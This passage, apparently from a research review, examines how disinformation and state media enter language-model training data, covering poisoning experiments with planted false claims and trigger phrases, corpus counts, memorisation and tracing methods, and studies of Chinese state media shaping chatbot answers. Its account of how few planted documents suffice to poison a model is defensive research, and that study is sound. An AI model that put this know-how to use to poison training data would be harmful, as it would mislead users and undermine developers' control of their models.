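How far this applies to a debunked meme depends on how the debunking is written. The documents in the experiment carried a warning at the top and then asserted the claim throughout. A web page that reprints a hoax under the word "FALSE" is fairly similar. A good fact-check instead denies the claim in the sentence that states it, gives the correct rule and explains who started the rumour. The appeals court's opinion in the Mackey case is closer to a good fact-check. Slocum and colleagues' documents don't show what a model would learn from such text. The tests by de la Fuente and colleagues don't show this either,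 because web search or post-training could explain why the chatbots refuted most false claims about voting.

A direct test would be to train copies of one base model on different texts about the same obscure false claim. The first copy would be trained on documents that assert the claim, the second on the same documents with a warning, the third on proper fact-checks, and the fourth on nothing about it. If the third copy affirmed the claim more often than the fourth, debunking would itself spread the falsehood to models. If it affirmed the claim less often, the large amount of text about the 2016 hoax would protect models against it.

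### The gap between these models and commercial ones

The researchers chose how much false text to use and put it directly into the training data. Their results show what would happen if that amount got past crawlers and filters, but they can't show how much gets into the training data of GPT, Gemini or Claude.

The models that researchers trained from scratch were small by commercial standards. The largest had 13 billion parameters and was trained on 260 billion tokens, about an eighth of the number Meta reported for Llama 2 in 2023. Slocum and colleagues worked with larger models, but they added the false claims after all other training, whereas the effect of a lie in a pretraining corpus has to last through all the training that follows. Souly and colleagues taught a 6.9-billion-parameter model to switch from English to German after a trigger phrase, and found that the effect slowly weakened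 as they continued training on clean text.

Concentrated training on one false claim also has side effects that a few scattered web pages probably wouldn't have. Sutradhar and Roger report that models trained on 10,000 documents about a single false fact became worse at distinguishing real from invented people, places and things. Some of the models' apparent belief in the false fact may come from this general decline. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) found that training on a single false fact biases a model's internal activity towards that subject. Using fewer documents or mixing in unrelated text reduced the bias, but also affected how far the model accepted the claim. Real disinformation is always mixed with vast amounts of unrelated text, so the strongest laboratory results may overstate its effect.

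Souly and colleagues did no post-training on the models they trained from scratch, and Zhang and colleagues post-trained theirs on two public datasets. Commercial developers do far more post-training, so fewer planted claims might survive in their models.

Most of the planted text was also artificial, written by language models to make the trained model learn the false claims. Articles from a real campaign mix false claims with opinion, true news and claims that contradict one another. Waight and colleagues came closer to real conditions by further pretraining an open model on actual Chinese state news.

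Developers could fill much of this gap themselves. Zhang and colleagues suggest that developers plant harmless triggers in their own large training runs, at several known doses, and check which ones still work when training ends. The same method could work for harmless false claims, such as the opening hours of a museum that doesn't exist. A developer could plant some of these claims with no competing text and others alongside true pages that contradict them, then ask the finished chatbot about each one with search turned off.

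## Known disinformation in training data, and whether answers can be traced to it

Researchers have to count pages in real corpora to find out how much false text the open web supplies. Nobody has a complete list of false pages, so they mostly count pages from outlets whose owners they know. These counts give a fair estimate of how much government-run news reaches models, but a much rougher estimate of how much disinformation does.

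### State media in open corpora

Li and colleagues used State Media Monitor, a database that rates outlets on seven levels of government control. They grouped the three most controlled levels as "controlled" and the other four as "independent". They used a language model to find candidate web addresses for the outlets and checked them by hand. They then extracted every page on those sites from FineWeb and FineWeb-2, two public corpora of filtered Common Crawl text. The filtering makes these pages closer to what models learn from than the raw archive is. The collection has 118 million articles from 136 countries, but only 58 million distinct addresses, because FineWeb removes duplicates within each Common Crawl release but not across releases.

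While controlled outlets' share of English state media pages rose from 39% to 93%, all state media together fell from 0.36% of English pages in 2013 to 0.19% in 2025. The published percentages imply roughly these numbers of pages:

| | First crawl, 2013 | Last crawl, mid-2025 |
|---|---|---|
| All English pages | 215 million | 197 million |
| Controlled state media | 300,000 | 350,000 |
| Independent state media | 470,000 | 20,000 |

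The number of controlled pages grew by about a sixth, while the independent ones almost disappeared. Controlled state media rose from about 0.14% to 0.18% of all English pages. Its share had been nearly 0.4% in early 2017, so a model trained only on the 2025 crawl would get less than half as much of it per page as one trained on the early 2017 crawl.

Li and colleagues date the final rise to late 2024, but their figures for single crawls show it starting earlier. The controlled share was 66% in mid-2023 and already about 80% by May 2024. *Is Misinformation More Open?* (2025) supports their explanation that publishers were blocking crawlers. It compared the robots.txt files of news sites, using snapshots from September 2023 to May 2025. Of the reputable sites that had such a file, 60.0% disallowed at least one AI crawler from the entire site, compared with 9.1% of misinformation sites. Reputable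 sites kept adding restrictions during this period, while misinformation sites mostly didn't.

State Media Monitor's ratings, including "controlled", don't measure whether an article is true. Li and colleagues used the 2025 ratings throughout, and that year the database moved the US Agency for Global Media, the parent of Voice of America, from independent to controlled. The agency's pages make up 58.3% of the 15.7 million from the United States, or about 9.2 million. That is more than Russia's 8.3 million, so the largest block of "controlled" English pages comes from American broadcasters that the database had rated independent a year earlier. Al Jazeera and South Africa's state media are also rated controlled.

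State media make up far more of the text in some smaller languages. They account for 17.8% of FineWeb-2's pages in Uyghur and 7.8% in Belarusian. FineWeb-2 has only 166,000 Uyghur pages, so about 30,000 articles are enough to reach that share, whereas around seven million Russian state media pages make up only 1.0% of the Russian text. If a model learns a claim roughly in proportion to how much of the relevant text asserts it, a government could dominate a subject in Uyghur with a few thousand pages. A high share isn't always a sign of propaganda, though. The state media pages in Scottish Gaelic (6.4% of the total) and Māori (6.8%) all come from independent broadcasters.

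In their retrieval experiment, Li and colleagues asked four models, the largest of them GPT-4o, 720 questions in several languages about who owns 251 disputed territories. Retrieving state media lowered the answers' agreement with Wikipedia in 8 of 16 set-ups and raised it in 2. Retrieving Wikipedia articles raised it in 7 of 8, as expected, since Wikipedia was also the answer key. Answers differed more between languages when the models retrieved only from outlets in the country associated with each question's language. Pooling articles from all the countries claiming a territory made the answers more consistent but produced the least agreement with Wikipedia.

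### Matching a corpus to a model's opinions

Counting pages in training data doesn't show that those pages changed any model's answers. In *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*, Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025) compared the opinions in a corpus with those of the model trained on it. They used language models to label samples from six datasets used to train OLMo 3, Falcon 2 and Pythia. Left-leaning documents outnumbered right-leaning ones in all six, by a factor of 1.7 to 2.6 in pretraining data and 4.5 to 6.3 in post-training data. Across eight policy issues, such as migration and welfare, the correlation between the stances in the documents and those of the model trained on them averaged 0.88.

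Ceron and colleagues say that this doesn't establish cause. Eight issues are also a small sample, and the correlation for Pythia, 0.66, was not statistically significant. The pretraining corpora also resemble one another, with an average correlation of 0.96 between their stances, so a model's opinions would match a corpus it wasn't trained on almost as well as its own. The method can show that models resemble web text in general, but not which text they learned from, and averaging would hide the effect of a single planted claim.

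### Pravda, RT and Doppelgänger in Common Crawl

DFRLab searched Common Crawl for text from particular campaigns. The archive contained 37 articles from the main English-language site of the Pravda network in November 2024 and about 40,000 a year later. Those 40,000 articles equal about 0.002% of a single Common Crawl release, which has about 2 billion pages. DFRLab still writes that the material "will almost certainly skew future LLM responses" on subjects that matter to Russian foreign policy.

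The count doesn't justify that much confidence, because most archived pages never reach a model. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, estimated how many pages survive the filters for Dolma 3, the corpus behind Olmo 3. They took ordinary web pages with comment sections and replaced the comments with their own text. About 29% of the pages passed the rules on length, repetition and similar features. The English-language filter then kept 40% of those, and the quality classifier kept 47% of the remainder, leaving 5.5% of the original pages.

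If Pravda's articles passed the filters at the same rate as pages with comments, about 2,200 of the 40,000 would remain. Slocum and colleagues needed 2,000 to 10,000 documents about one claim before a model accepted it, whereas the Pravda articles are spread over thousands of subjects. This comparison is rough, since news articles may pass the filters more or less often than pages with comments, and a model might accept an obscure story after seeing fewer documents.

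DFRLab then tested whether the base version of Meta's Llama 3.1 405B had memorised text from these campaigns. The model's training data ends in December 2023, before most Pravda articles existed, so DFRLab tested older material. It gave the model the opening of a January 2023 RT article that promoted a false story about US biolabs in Ukraine, and the model completed the article almost word for word. Common Crawl had archived the article at least 17 times in 2023. The model also reproduced most of a press release from CGTN, a Chinese state broadcaster, about a documentary on the Iraq War. It reproduced nothing from Doppelgänger's Reliable Russian News, although Common Crawl had archived nearly 10,000 of that site's pages.

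The RT result is good evidence that Meta trained the model on the article, or on long extracts from it, because a model is very unlikely to reproduce a long article by chance. The text could have come from a site that copied RT rather than from RT's own page. *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On* (2025) adds that whether a text was "in" the training data depends on how much overlap with other documents one allows. For disinformation, it hardly matters whether the model saw the original or a copy, since both would spread the same story.

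The failure with Reliable Russian News is much harder to interpret. Meta's filters may have removed the site, or Meta may have trained on thousands of its articles, with too few copies of each for the model to recite any. DFRLab reasonably concludes that archiving a page doesn't guarantee that a model will learn from it. But it also says that Doppelgänger "has made little progress in compromising LLMs". A test of recitation can't establish that, because a model could have absorbed the site's main claims without being able to repeat a single article.

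### How researchers measure memorisation

*Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models* (Carlini, Lee and colleagues, 2022) tests whether a model has memorised a passage from its training text by giving it the $k$ tokens that come before the passage. The model always picks the most probable next token. If it produces the passage exactly, the passage is "extractable with $k$ tokens of context". The passages were 50 tokens long, or about 25 words.

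The researchers tested the GPT-Neo models, which have 125 million to 6 billion parameters, on text from the Pile. A tenfold increase in size raised the share of extractable passages by 19 percentage points, or about 32 points from the smallest model to the largest. The models rarely recited passages that appeared only a few times in the corpus, but they recited passages with hundreds of copies much more often. The largest model completed 33% of passages when given 50 tokens of context and 65% when given 450. These rates are much higher than for typical text because the researchers chose many heavily duplicated passages. They estimated that the largest model had memorised at least 1% of the whole Pile.

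Some text is so predictable that a model can complete it without having trained on it. To account for this, Carlini and colleagues gave the same prompts to GPT-2, which had a different training corpus. It completed about 6% of the passages, mostly number sequences and stock phrases, while a GPT-Neo model of similar size completed 40%. DFRLab doesn't describe a similar comparison. A 2024 RT article on the same subject would have allowed one, since Llama 3.1 couldn't have trained on it.

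Later work has mostly confirmed these trends:

- *Memorization Dynamics of Fill-in-the-Middle Pretraining* (2026) found less verbatim memorisation in a model with 1 billion parameters than in one with 3 billion.
- *Meta-memorization and memorization scaling laws in transformers* (2026) found that larger models memorise faster even when the training sequences have no statistical structure, so they can't just be better at guessing.
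- *Shared Path* (2025) found that longer prompts usually brought out more memorised text in multilingual models. Larger models usually memorised more, but the largest model in one family memorised less than a smaller one.

In *Hubble*, Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025) measured the effect of copies more directly by inserting the texts themselves. They trained models with 1 billion and 8 billion parameters on 100 billion or 500 billion tokens, and added book passages, invented biographies and other texts up to 256 times each. The same number of copies produced less memorisation in the larger corpus, so the texts' share of the corpus mattered, unlike in Souly and colleagues' experiments with triggers. The final model didn't remember texts that appeared only in the first quarter of training, while those that appeared only in the last quarter were easier to extract than texts spread throughout.

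Testing only for exact recitation misses much of what a model has learned. When Wei and colleagues inserted Wikipedia passages into the training data four times each, the 8-billion-parameter model assigned them measurably higher probability than passages it had never seen. The recitation test showed a difference only at 16 copies. *Memorization in Language Models through the Lens of Intrinsic Dimension* (2025) points out that near-duplicates account for most memorised text in large corpora, so tests that count only exact copies probably underestimate memorisation.

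A more sensitive test of Reliable Russian News would therefore compare the probabilities that Llama 3.1 assigns to the site's articles from 2023 with those it assigns to similar articles that the site published after the training cutoff. This test is possible because the model's weights are public. If the older articles were consistently more probable, Meta probably trained on at least some of them, even if the model could not reproduce any.

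### Reciting a text and asserting its claim

To find out what a model asserts, a tester has to ask it a question. A base model completing an RT article about biolabs is predicting how that article continues. Given the opening of a fact-check about the same biolabs, it would probably continue with a denial. A model could also recite the first paragraph of the appeals court's opinion in the Mackey case, including the false voting instruction, and still tell every user that they can't vote by text.

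A model can also use a claim that it can't recite. Wei and colleagues trained some models on many paraphrases of each invented biography instead of exact copies. When given only a person's name, the 8-billion-parameter model trained on paraphrases was better at supplying facts about that person than the one trained on exact copies, at least when there were many versions of the biography. This fits Slocum and colleagues' finding that varied documents help a model use a false claim in other tasks. It also suggests that recitation tests could miss the most effective kind of campaign, one that repeats a few claims in thousands of differently worded articles.

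Tests on base models can also exaggerate what a finished chatbot would do. Graf and colleagues trained models on data in which 0.1% of the text favoured one company over a competitor, such as Boeing over Airbus. In the model with 1.3 billion parameters, this text raised the rate of preference for the favoured company by 19.0 percentage points before post-training, but only 2.6 points remained afterwards. In the smallest model, with 65 million parameters, the effect fell from 18.6 points to 7.4. Zhang and colleagues found a more lasting effect in similar experiments, so how much survives may depend heavily on the post-training. Waight and colleagues tested phrase memorisation directly on commercial chatbots, as part of a longer chain of evidence.

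### Searching a corpus for exact matches

If a model asserts a false claim, the most direct way to look for a source is to search its training text for the words of the answer. *OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) presents a tool that does this for the Allen Institute for AI's OLMo models. For the largest model, it searches 3.2 billion documents (4.6 trillion tokens), including the post-training data.

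Reading through that much text for every answer would be far too slow, so the tool relies on a search engine called infini-gram. This makes a list of every position in the corpus and sorts it by the text that starts there, as a dictionary sorts words. To find a phrase, it looks at the middle of the list, discards the half that can't contain the phrase, and repeats. About 42 such steps are enough to search 4.6 trillion positions. OLMoTrace then works in five stages:

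1. It finds the longest runs of tokens in the answer that also occur word for word in the training data. A run can't continue past a full stop or a line break.
2. It keeps the runs least likely to occur by chance, up to 5% of the number of tokens in the answer. For an answer of 458 tokens, the average in the researchers' test, this is 23 runs.
3. It fetches up to ten documents that contain each run.
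4. It merges overlapping runs, and combines excerpts from the same document.
5. It ranks the documents by how much of their vocabulary they share with the question and the answer.

The second stage scores a run by multiplying together the frequencies of its tokens in the whole corpus:

$$P(\text{run}) = \prod_i p(t_i)$$

An example with invented frequencies shows why a short match means so little. Suppose "vote" and "text" each make up one token in 10,000, and "by" makes up one in 200. The product for "vote by text" is then $5 \times 10^{-11}$, so the phrase would appear about 230 times in a corpus of 4.6 trillion tokens even if the words were in random order.

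The search takes about 4.5 seconds per answer on one machine with 64 virtual processors and 40 terabytes of disk space. It needs by far the fewest computing resources of any tracing method, but it requires the model's complete training data. Its main weakness is that it finds only identical wording. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) tested OLMoTrace on code with renamed variables. OLMoTrace worked well on excerpts of 7 tokens but did much worse than a competing method on those longer than 15, because each new name broke up the match. Paraphrasing would probably make disinformation hard to trace for the same reason.

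Tracing an answer to its source gets harder when developers have a language model rewrite web pages before training on them. In tests by Graf and colleagues, about two thirds of the planted claims kept their meaning after this rewriting. A developer who searched the original pages for the chatbot's wording might find nothing, even though the claim came from one of them.

A match doesn't prove that the document caused the answer, either. Liu and colleagues warn against treating the documents their tool finds as causes, or even as support for the answer. A fact-check that quotes a lie will match the answer as closely as a page that asserts it. The documents are also often only loosely relevant. An AI grader gave the top-ranked document an average relevance score of 1.82 on a scale from 0 to 3.

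### Estimating a document's influence

Influence functions address cause more directly. They estimate how much the probability of an answer would change if a particular document had counted slightly more or less in training. For a question $q$, an answer $a$ and a document $d$, the estimate is roughly

$$I(d) \approx \nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(a \mid q)^{\top}\, H^{-1}\, \nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(d)$$

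The first factor is the direction of change in the model's weights $\theta$ that would make the answer more probable. The last is the direction in which training on the document pushes those weights. The document makes the answer more probable if the two directions roughly agree, and less probable if they oppose each other. The matrix $H$ describes how much a change in each direction would worsen the model's fit to the rest of the training data. Unlike a search for matching words, this method could in principle identify a paraphrase in another language as a source of the answer, or show that a fact-check had made a false answer less likely.

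This method also takes a great deal of computation. For a model with 7 billion parameters, $H$ would have about $5 \times 10^{19}$ entries, so nobody can compute it in full. Roger Grosse and colleagues introduced an approximation in 2023 that works for large language models. *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2024) uses this approximation and reports that it predicts a document's effect better than other kinds of influence function. But researchers still have to calculate the last factor for each document, which takes about as much computation as training on that document once, so checking a whole corpus would take roughly as much as training the model again. Liu and colleagues consider the method intractable for trillions of tokens, although *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining* (2024) tries to scale it to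 pretraining.

In practice, researchers have to apply the method to a sample or a shortlist, and can miss any document they left out. The estimate also applies only to small changes near the finished model. If a thousand pages make the same claim, each may seem unimportant because the others can largely substitute for it, even if the model would never have learned the claim without the whole group.

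### Removing documents and retraining

The surest way to measure how a set of documents affected a model is to train the model again without them. In *Rewriting History*, Nadkarni, Elazar and colleagues (2025) used less compute by repeating only a short stretch of training. The Allen Institute has published saved versions of OLMo 2 from different points in its training, along with the training data in its original order, so the researchers could go back to just before the model learned certain facts, replace the relevant documents, and rerun the next 150 to 500 training steps.

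They tried this with simple facts, such as Paris being the capital of France. When they replaced every document in that stretch that mentioned both "Paris" and "France", the model learned fewer of these facts, but its accuracy stayed 31 to 67 percentage points above that of a simple guessing rule. Learning stopped only when they replaced every document that mentioned either name. This required replacing 17% to 44% of all the documents, while the milder version replaced at most 5%. Accuracy on other facts hardly changed in either case.

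Harder questions gave similar results. The researchers used a standard search method to find the documents most relevant to a set of science questions, and replaced them. The 7-billion-parameter model's accuracy fell from 80.6% to 50.6%, still above the 25% it would have scored by always choosing the most common answer. Some of the remaining accuracy must have come from documents that the search didn't rank highly, or from earlier in the model's training.

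If a false answer becomes rarer after researchers remove a set of pages from the training data, those pages probably contributed to it. If the answer persists, the pages may still have contributed, because the model could have learned the same claim from other pages. Small differences are hard to interpret because even identical runs on the same data produced slightly different models. Nadkarni and colleagues attribute this variation to how training is split across many processors, and they ran each version three to five times to allow for it.

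### Tracing "Vote by Text"

Suppose Olmo 3, whose training data is public, said that Californians can vote through a service called "Vote by Text". Suppose it said this with web search off, even when asked neutrally, and rejected other made-up methods such as voting by voicemail.

An investigator could start by running the answer through OLMoTrace. The tool would probably highlight generic phrases such as "secure and easy-to-use", which appear on many pages about software. A direct search for "vote by text", "text your vote", "vote via SMS" and the number from the 2016 images would be more useful. In this example, the search finds 8,000 pages and the investigator reads a random 400. The counts below are invented.

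| Content of the page | Pages in the sample |
|---|---|
| Television contests, registration or reminders by text | 310 |
| The 2016 hoax, described as false | 62 |
| True accounts of remote voting, such as Britain's 2002 trials | 20 |
| A statement that Americans can vote by text | 8 |

Eight pages out of 400 is 2%, which suggests about 160 false pages among the 8,000. Allowing for chance in the sample, the true number could be from about 80 to 310. To find the rest, the investigator would have to read all 8,000 pages or have a language model sort them. The pages' dates and addresses might connect some of them to the people who spread the hoax. Others might be jokes, or posts by people who had fallen for it.

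Next, the investigator could estimate how much these pages influenced the false answer, and how much the pages about television contests and British elections did. If the harmless pages had more influence, the model probably combined true statements into a false one. The estimates could also show whether the fact-checks made the false answer more likely instead of less likely.

Removing the 160 pages would be the best test, but the shortcut used by Nadkarni and colleagues wouldn't work well here. The pages would be scattered across 5.9 trillion tokens of training data, so a stretch covering 1% of training would contain only one or two of them. The investigator would have to train the whole model again without the pages, and preferably once more with 160 random pages about voting removed instead, to check that any difference wasn't noise. A developer is unlikely to pay for that to explain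 a single wrong answer. A cheaper experiment would be to put all 160 pages into one short stretch of training. This would show whether the pages can teach a model the claim, but not whether Olmo 3 learned it from them.

The investigator could question Llama 2 but could not trace its answer to the training data without having the corpus to search or remove pages from. Common Crawl's releases from before September 2022 could show that a false page was available to Meta, but not that Meta used it. Because the model's weights are public, the investigator could still estimate how a page from the archive would affect the answer, but the estimate would be hypothetical unless the page was in the training data.

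Membership inference can offer some evidence on that point by using a model's behaviour to guess whether a particular text was in its training data. *The Surprising Effectiveness of Membership Inference with Simple N-Gram Coverage* (2025) describes a version that needs only the model's output. The tester gives the model the first part of a document, collects several continuations, and measures how closely they resemble the real one. A close match suggests that the document was in the training data, because models tend to produce text more like the documents they learned from. But in tests on Wei and colleagues' models, membership inference became easier as the number of copies rose, so it would be least reliable for an obscure post that appeared once or twice. Even a correct result would show only that Llama 2 had learned from the page, not that the page led it to recommend "Vote by Text".

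Meta could trace answers much better because it has the training corpus. Liu and colleagues say their tool works for any language model whose provider has the full training data, and they have published the core of its code.

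## A study that follows Chinese state media from training data to answers

Researchers outside the big AI companies can't search the training data behind commercial chatbots, so Waight and colleagues built an indirect case from six studies. The first looks for Chinese state-coordinated media in an open corpus, and the last compares what chatbots tell people about governments in 37 countries. China is convenient to study because its government gets many newspapers to print the same articles, which gives researchers a known body of text to search for.

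### State-coordinated text in an open corpus

The team used two collections of articles. The first came from earlier research on scripted news. *Speaking with One Voice*, a summary from the Stanford research centre SCCEI, describes how researchers linked over 1,000 leaked propaganda directives to coordinated articles in 46 Chinese newspapers. Government-run outlets such as Xinhua write these articles, and the Communist Party's Publicity Department typically orders other papers to run them. The second collection came from Xuexi Qiangguo, the party's official study app.

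Waight and colleagues compared both collections with the 189.5 million Chinese-language documents in CulturaX, a public corpus assembled from web crawls. *How much Chinese state coordinated media appears in LLM training data?*, a page on the study's companion website, explains the method. Software split each text into sequences of five words and counted them. The similarity of two texts is

$$\cos(a,b)=\frac{a\cdot b}{\lVert a\rVert\,\lVert b\rVert}$$

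where $a$ and $b$ are the two lists of counts. Texts with no sequence in common score 0 and identical texts score 1. The researchers counted a document as a match if it scored at least 0.2 against either collection. Suppose a web page and a state article each contain 400 different sequences, once each. They would have to share 80 of them to match. A critical essay of the same length that quoted only 20 of the article's sequences would score 0.05 and would not count.

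About 3.1 million Chinese documents in the corpus, or 1.64%, closely resembled state-coordinated media. The rate was much higher for political subjects and peaked at 24% among documents that mention the party's plenums, the meetings of its Central Committee.

The matches outnumber pages from Chinese-language Wikipedia by about 41 to 1. This ratio probably overstates the imbalance in a commercial model's training data, because developers often add a full copy of Wikipedia to the pages they crawl.

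Only 12% of the matching documents came from known government or news sites. The rest presumably came from blogs, forums, company pages and other sites that had reposted official text. A developer who blocked every official site would therefore keep most of the matching text. Pages from Chinese government and court websites make up 1.65% of the corpus, and they can't overlap much with the matching documents, since few of those came from such sites.

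### Phrases that commercial models can complete

CulturaX is only a stand-in for the private corpora of commercial developers, who could have filtered this material out. To check whether they had, the team tested whether five models from OpenAI and Anthropic could finish phrases typical of state-coordinated media. According to *Memorization Evidence*, the team used a statistical method called LASSO to select 2,000 distinctive 20-word phrases, half from state-coordinated media and half from general web text in CulturaX. They then gave each model the first half of each phrase to continue.

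The researchers counted how many characters they would have to insert, delete or replace to turn the model's continuation into the real ending. They treated the phrase as memorised if the count was less than 40% of the ending's length. For a 20-character ending, the model could make up to seven errors.

The models completed 3% to 10% of the state-coordinated phrases, a rate at least as high as for general web phrases. If developers had removed most state-coordinated text from the training data, their models should have done worse on those phrases than on the general ones.

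This is still weaker evidence than DFRLab's long completion of an RT article. Chinese official prose uses many stock phrases, so a model could guess some endings or learn them from speeches and government notices. Carlini and colleagues' comparison model completed about 6% of passages from a corpus it hadn't trained on, so a completion rate of a few per cent needs a baseline. A model trained on little Chinese state media could serve as that baseline, though it would probably also write worse Chinese.

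### More training on state news

The team then tested whether state-coordinated text changes a model's answers, which neither of these findings shows. They gave additional pretraining to the 13-billion-parameter version of Llama 2. According to the Fortune article *‘Multi-part case study on China’s media’* (Osmonbekov, 2026), they chose this model because its training data contained little or no Chinese state media. They trained separate copies on scripted news, on unscripted news from state-controlled outlets, and on general Chinese-language text from CulturaX. They then used GPT-4o to judge whether each copy's answers about Chinese politics were more favourable to the government than those of Llama 2 without the additional pretraining.

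If the training had no effect, a copy would win about half of these comparisons. After training on 6,400 scripted articles, the copy won nearly 80% when the questions were in Chinese. *How state coordinated media exposure during pretraining shapes model responses* reports that all three kinds of text made the answers more favourable, with scripted news having the largest effect and general web text the smallest.

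The copy trained on general text is the right control, since any additional Chinese text may change how Llama 2 answers in Chinese. The figure of nearly 80% includes any such change. Only the gap between the copy trained on scripted news and the copy trained on general text can show the effect of the scripted news itself.

The largest set used for additional training contained 64,000 scripted articles. Before this training, Llama 2 answered in Chinese that China is an autocracy. Afterwards, it answered that China is a democratic country whose socialist system reflects "people's democracy".

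By commercial standards, 6,400 articles is a small amount of training data. At the rate found in CulturaX, a developer would collect that many matching documents in about 390,000 Chinese pages. But those pages would also contain about 60 other documents for every match, whereas the copy of Llama 2 was given only scripted news in its additional training. The researchers also caution in Good Authority's *State media control impacts the output of U.S.-based LLMs* that recently added documents influence a model more than older ones.

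The additional training affected answers in Chinese more than answers in English. Among other languages, the effect spilled over most into traditional Chinese and Japanese, probably because they share many characters, and therefore tokens, with simplified Chinese. This gave the team a prediction to test on commercial models. If those models had learned from similar text, they should describe China's government more favourably in Chinese than in English.

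### The same question in two languages

Nine people compared pairs of GPT-3.5's answers to the same question, one asked in Chinese and one in English, without knowing which was which. For questions about China, they rated the Chinese-language answer as more favourable to the government 75.3% of the time. For other questions, their choices hardly differed from chance, which rules out the explanation that GPT-3.5 is just more positive about everything in Chinese.

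The team then used language models as judges to compare many more answers. The Chinese-language answer was more favourable in 68.8% of comparisons for Claude Sonnet, 72.6% for GPT-3.5, 84% for GPT-4o and 88.2% for Claude Opus. In the main analysis, GPT-4o judged OpenAI's models and Claude Opus judged Anthropic's, so each judge could have shared the biases of the models it was judging. It is some reassurance that people and the AI judge gave similar ratings for GPT-3.5.

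Researchers who write their own political questions might choose ones that happen to produce a gap, so in the fifth study Waight and colleagues used questions that real people had asked. These came from Chinese question-and-answer sites and from WildChat, a public collection of conversations with ChatGPT. The same pattern appeared, and larger models showed a larger gap. Chinese-language answers were also more favourable to Russia and North Korea, which would make sense if the models had learned from media that speak well of China's partners.

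### Press freedom in 37 countries

In the sixth study, the team tested whether the pattern extends beyond China. They chose 37 countries that are each home to at least 70% of the speakers of their national language. Turkmenistan qualifies, for example, but Spanish-speaking countries do not, and each of their governments controls only a small part of the Spanish-language web. Four models answered 6,051 prompts about the chosen countries' leaders and institutions, in both the national language and English. Judges chose the more favourable answer in each pair, and the team compared the results with the countries' scores on the World Press Freedom Index.

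For countries with little press freedom, answers in the national language tended to be more favourable than answers in English. For the freest countries, the two differed little, and the English answer was sometimes slightly more favourable.

The team needed all six studies because each kind of evidence covers a different link between the government's text and a chatbot's answer:

| Link | Evidence | What kind of evidence it is |
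|---|---|---|
| State-coordinated text enters training corpora | Matches in CulturaX | A direct count, in an open corpus |
| Commercial models learned from such text | Completed phrases | An indirect trace |
| The text changes a model's answers | Additional training of Llama 2 | A controlled experiment, on an open model |
| Commercial models favour China more in Chinese | Human raters, AI judges and real users' questions | An experiment on the language of the question, but not on the training data |
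| The same happens where other governments control the media | Comparison of 37 countries | A correlation |

Only the Llama 2 experiment changed the training text while holding the model fixed, so only that experiment shows that state news can cause more favourable answers. The researchers also asked commercial models the same question in two languages. These comparisons show that the choice of language changes the tone of the answer, but not why.

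### Other explanations for the language gap

A language gap could appear even if no model had learned from scripted articles. When a government punishes criticism, its citizens publish less of it, so the remaining text is more favorable to the authorities even if officials wrote none of it. The researchers include this mechanism in their account, and it would still be an effect of media control. But a model trained on little criticism of a government differs from one that repeats the government's words.

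The gap also depends on the English answers. Foreign journalists and exiles can write freely in English about Turkmenistan, so English text about its government may be unusually critical. The flyingpenguin blog post *State media control influences LLMs just look at George Washington* objects that the study's criteria for Chinese state propaganda apply equally to American narratives in English-language sources. This is a fair objection to treating English as neutral, because comparing answers across languages shows only that they differ, and either could be slanted. The objection is weaker against the Llama 2 experiment, which compared Chinese-language answers with other Chinese-language answers.

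Post-training is another possible cause. If developers do most of it in English, they may correct slanted answers less thoroughly in other languages. Chatbots also make more ordinary mistakes in some languages than in others. De la Fuente and colleagues found this with Spanish answers about American voting, and nobody has attributed that difference to government influence.

A model may also treat Chinese as a sign that the user lives in China and adjust its answer. Osmonbekov describes tests suggesting that models take local restrictions into account. Meta's Oversight Board, an independent body that reviews the company's content decisions, ran the tests. Ten commercial models refused an average of 34% of requests to write political criticism about five countries with restrictive speech laws, compared with 14% for five freer countries. When Gemini 3 Pro refused requests about Thailand and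 Cambodia, its reasoning nearly always mentioned criminal penalties or laws against insulting the monarch. The model could have learned about those laws from accurate text.

*An Analysis of Chinese Censorship Bias in LLMs* (2025), which Lantern summarises, compared simplified Chinese, the standard script in mainland China, with the traditional characters used in Taiwan and Hong Kong. Seven American models gave more neutral and less opinionated answers to prompts in simplified characters, and these answers were also closer to censored text. Because the prompts had the same meaning in both scripts, differences between Chinese and English can't explain the result. But the models may still be adjusting to the user, since the script is also a clue to where the user lives.

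*Controlling information in the age of AI* tested three Chinese chatbots with over 100 prompts. The chatbots responded almost identically in English, French, Japanese and Mandarin, either refusing to answer or following Beijing's official position. A company that deliberately restricts its chatbot can evidently do so in every language. A slant that is much stronger in one language, as in the American models, seems more likely to come from the training text, although uneven post-training could also cause it.

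The comparison across countries is also hard to interpret because countries with less press freedom may have less text online in their national languages, so models may simply be worse at those languages. To separate this from the effect of press freedom, researchers could compare countries with similar amounts of text but different levels of press freedom. Better still, they could train models on the same country's web text with and without the state-coordinated part.

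### The 2026 rerun

The paper spent almost a year and a half in review, and by the time it was published, companies had retired most of the models it tested. The team therefore repeated the commercial-model tests on newer models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Grok 4.3. *Model Audit* reports that every model was more favourable to Chinese leaders and institutions when asked in Chinese. This time a panel of six models judged the answers, which reduces the risk that a judge shares the biases of the model it is judging.

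The rerun also handled refusals differently. The original study sent them to the judge, where a refusal usually lost to a real answer. A model that refused a question in English and answered it in Chinese would therefore seem to favour China in Chinese, even if the Chinese answer was bland. The rerun avoids this problem by dropping any question that a model refused in either language, but this removes many questions, since Gemini 3.1 Pro refused 23.8% of them and DeepSeek V4 Pro 22.5%. These may well be the most sensitive questions, where any slant would matter most.

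The relationship with press freedom also held. Across 38 countries, less press freedom was associated with more favourable answers in the national language, with a correlation of −0.89 (−1 would be a perfect inverse relationship). *Cross-National Audit* reports about 135 prompts per country.

The newer models completed many more of the state-coordinated phrases than the original models did. Some of the increase may come from changes to the test. The team told the newer models to continue the text without comment and let them write up to 256 tokens, whereas the original models could write only 64. The new scoring, which the team also applied to the original models, counts a match if the phrase's ending appears anywhere in the continuation, so longer continuations have more chances to match.

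Even if the whole increase is real, it doesn't mean the newer corpora contain more state media. The models also got better at completing general web phrases, as one would expect from larger models that memorise more of all their training text.

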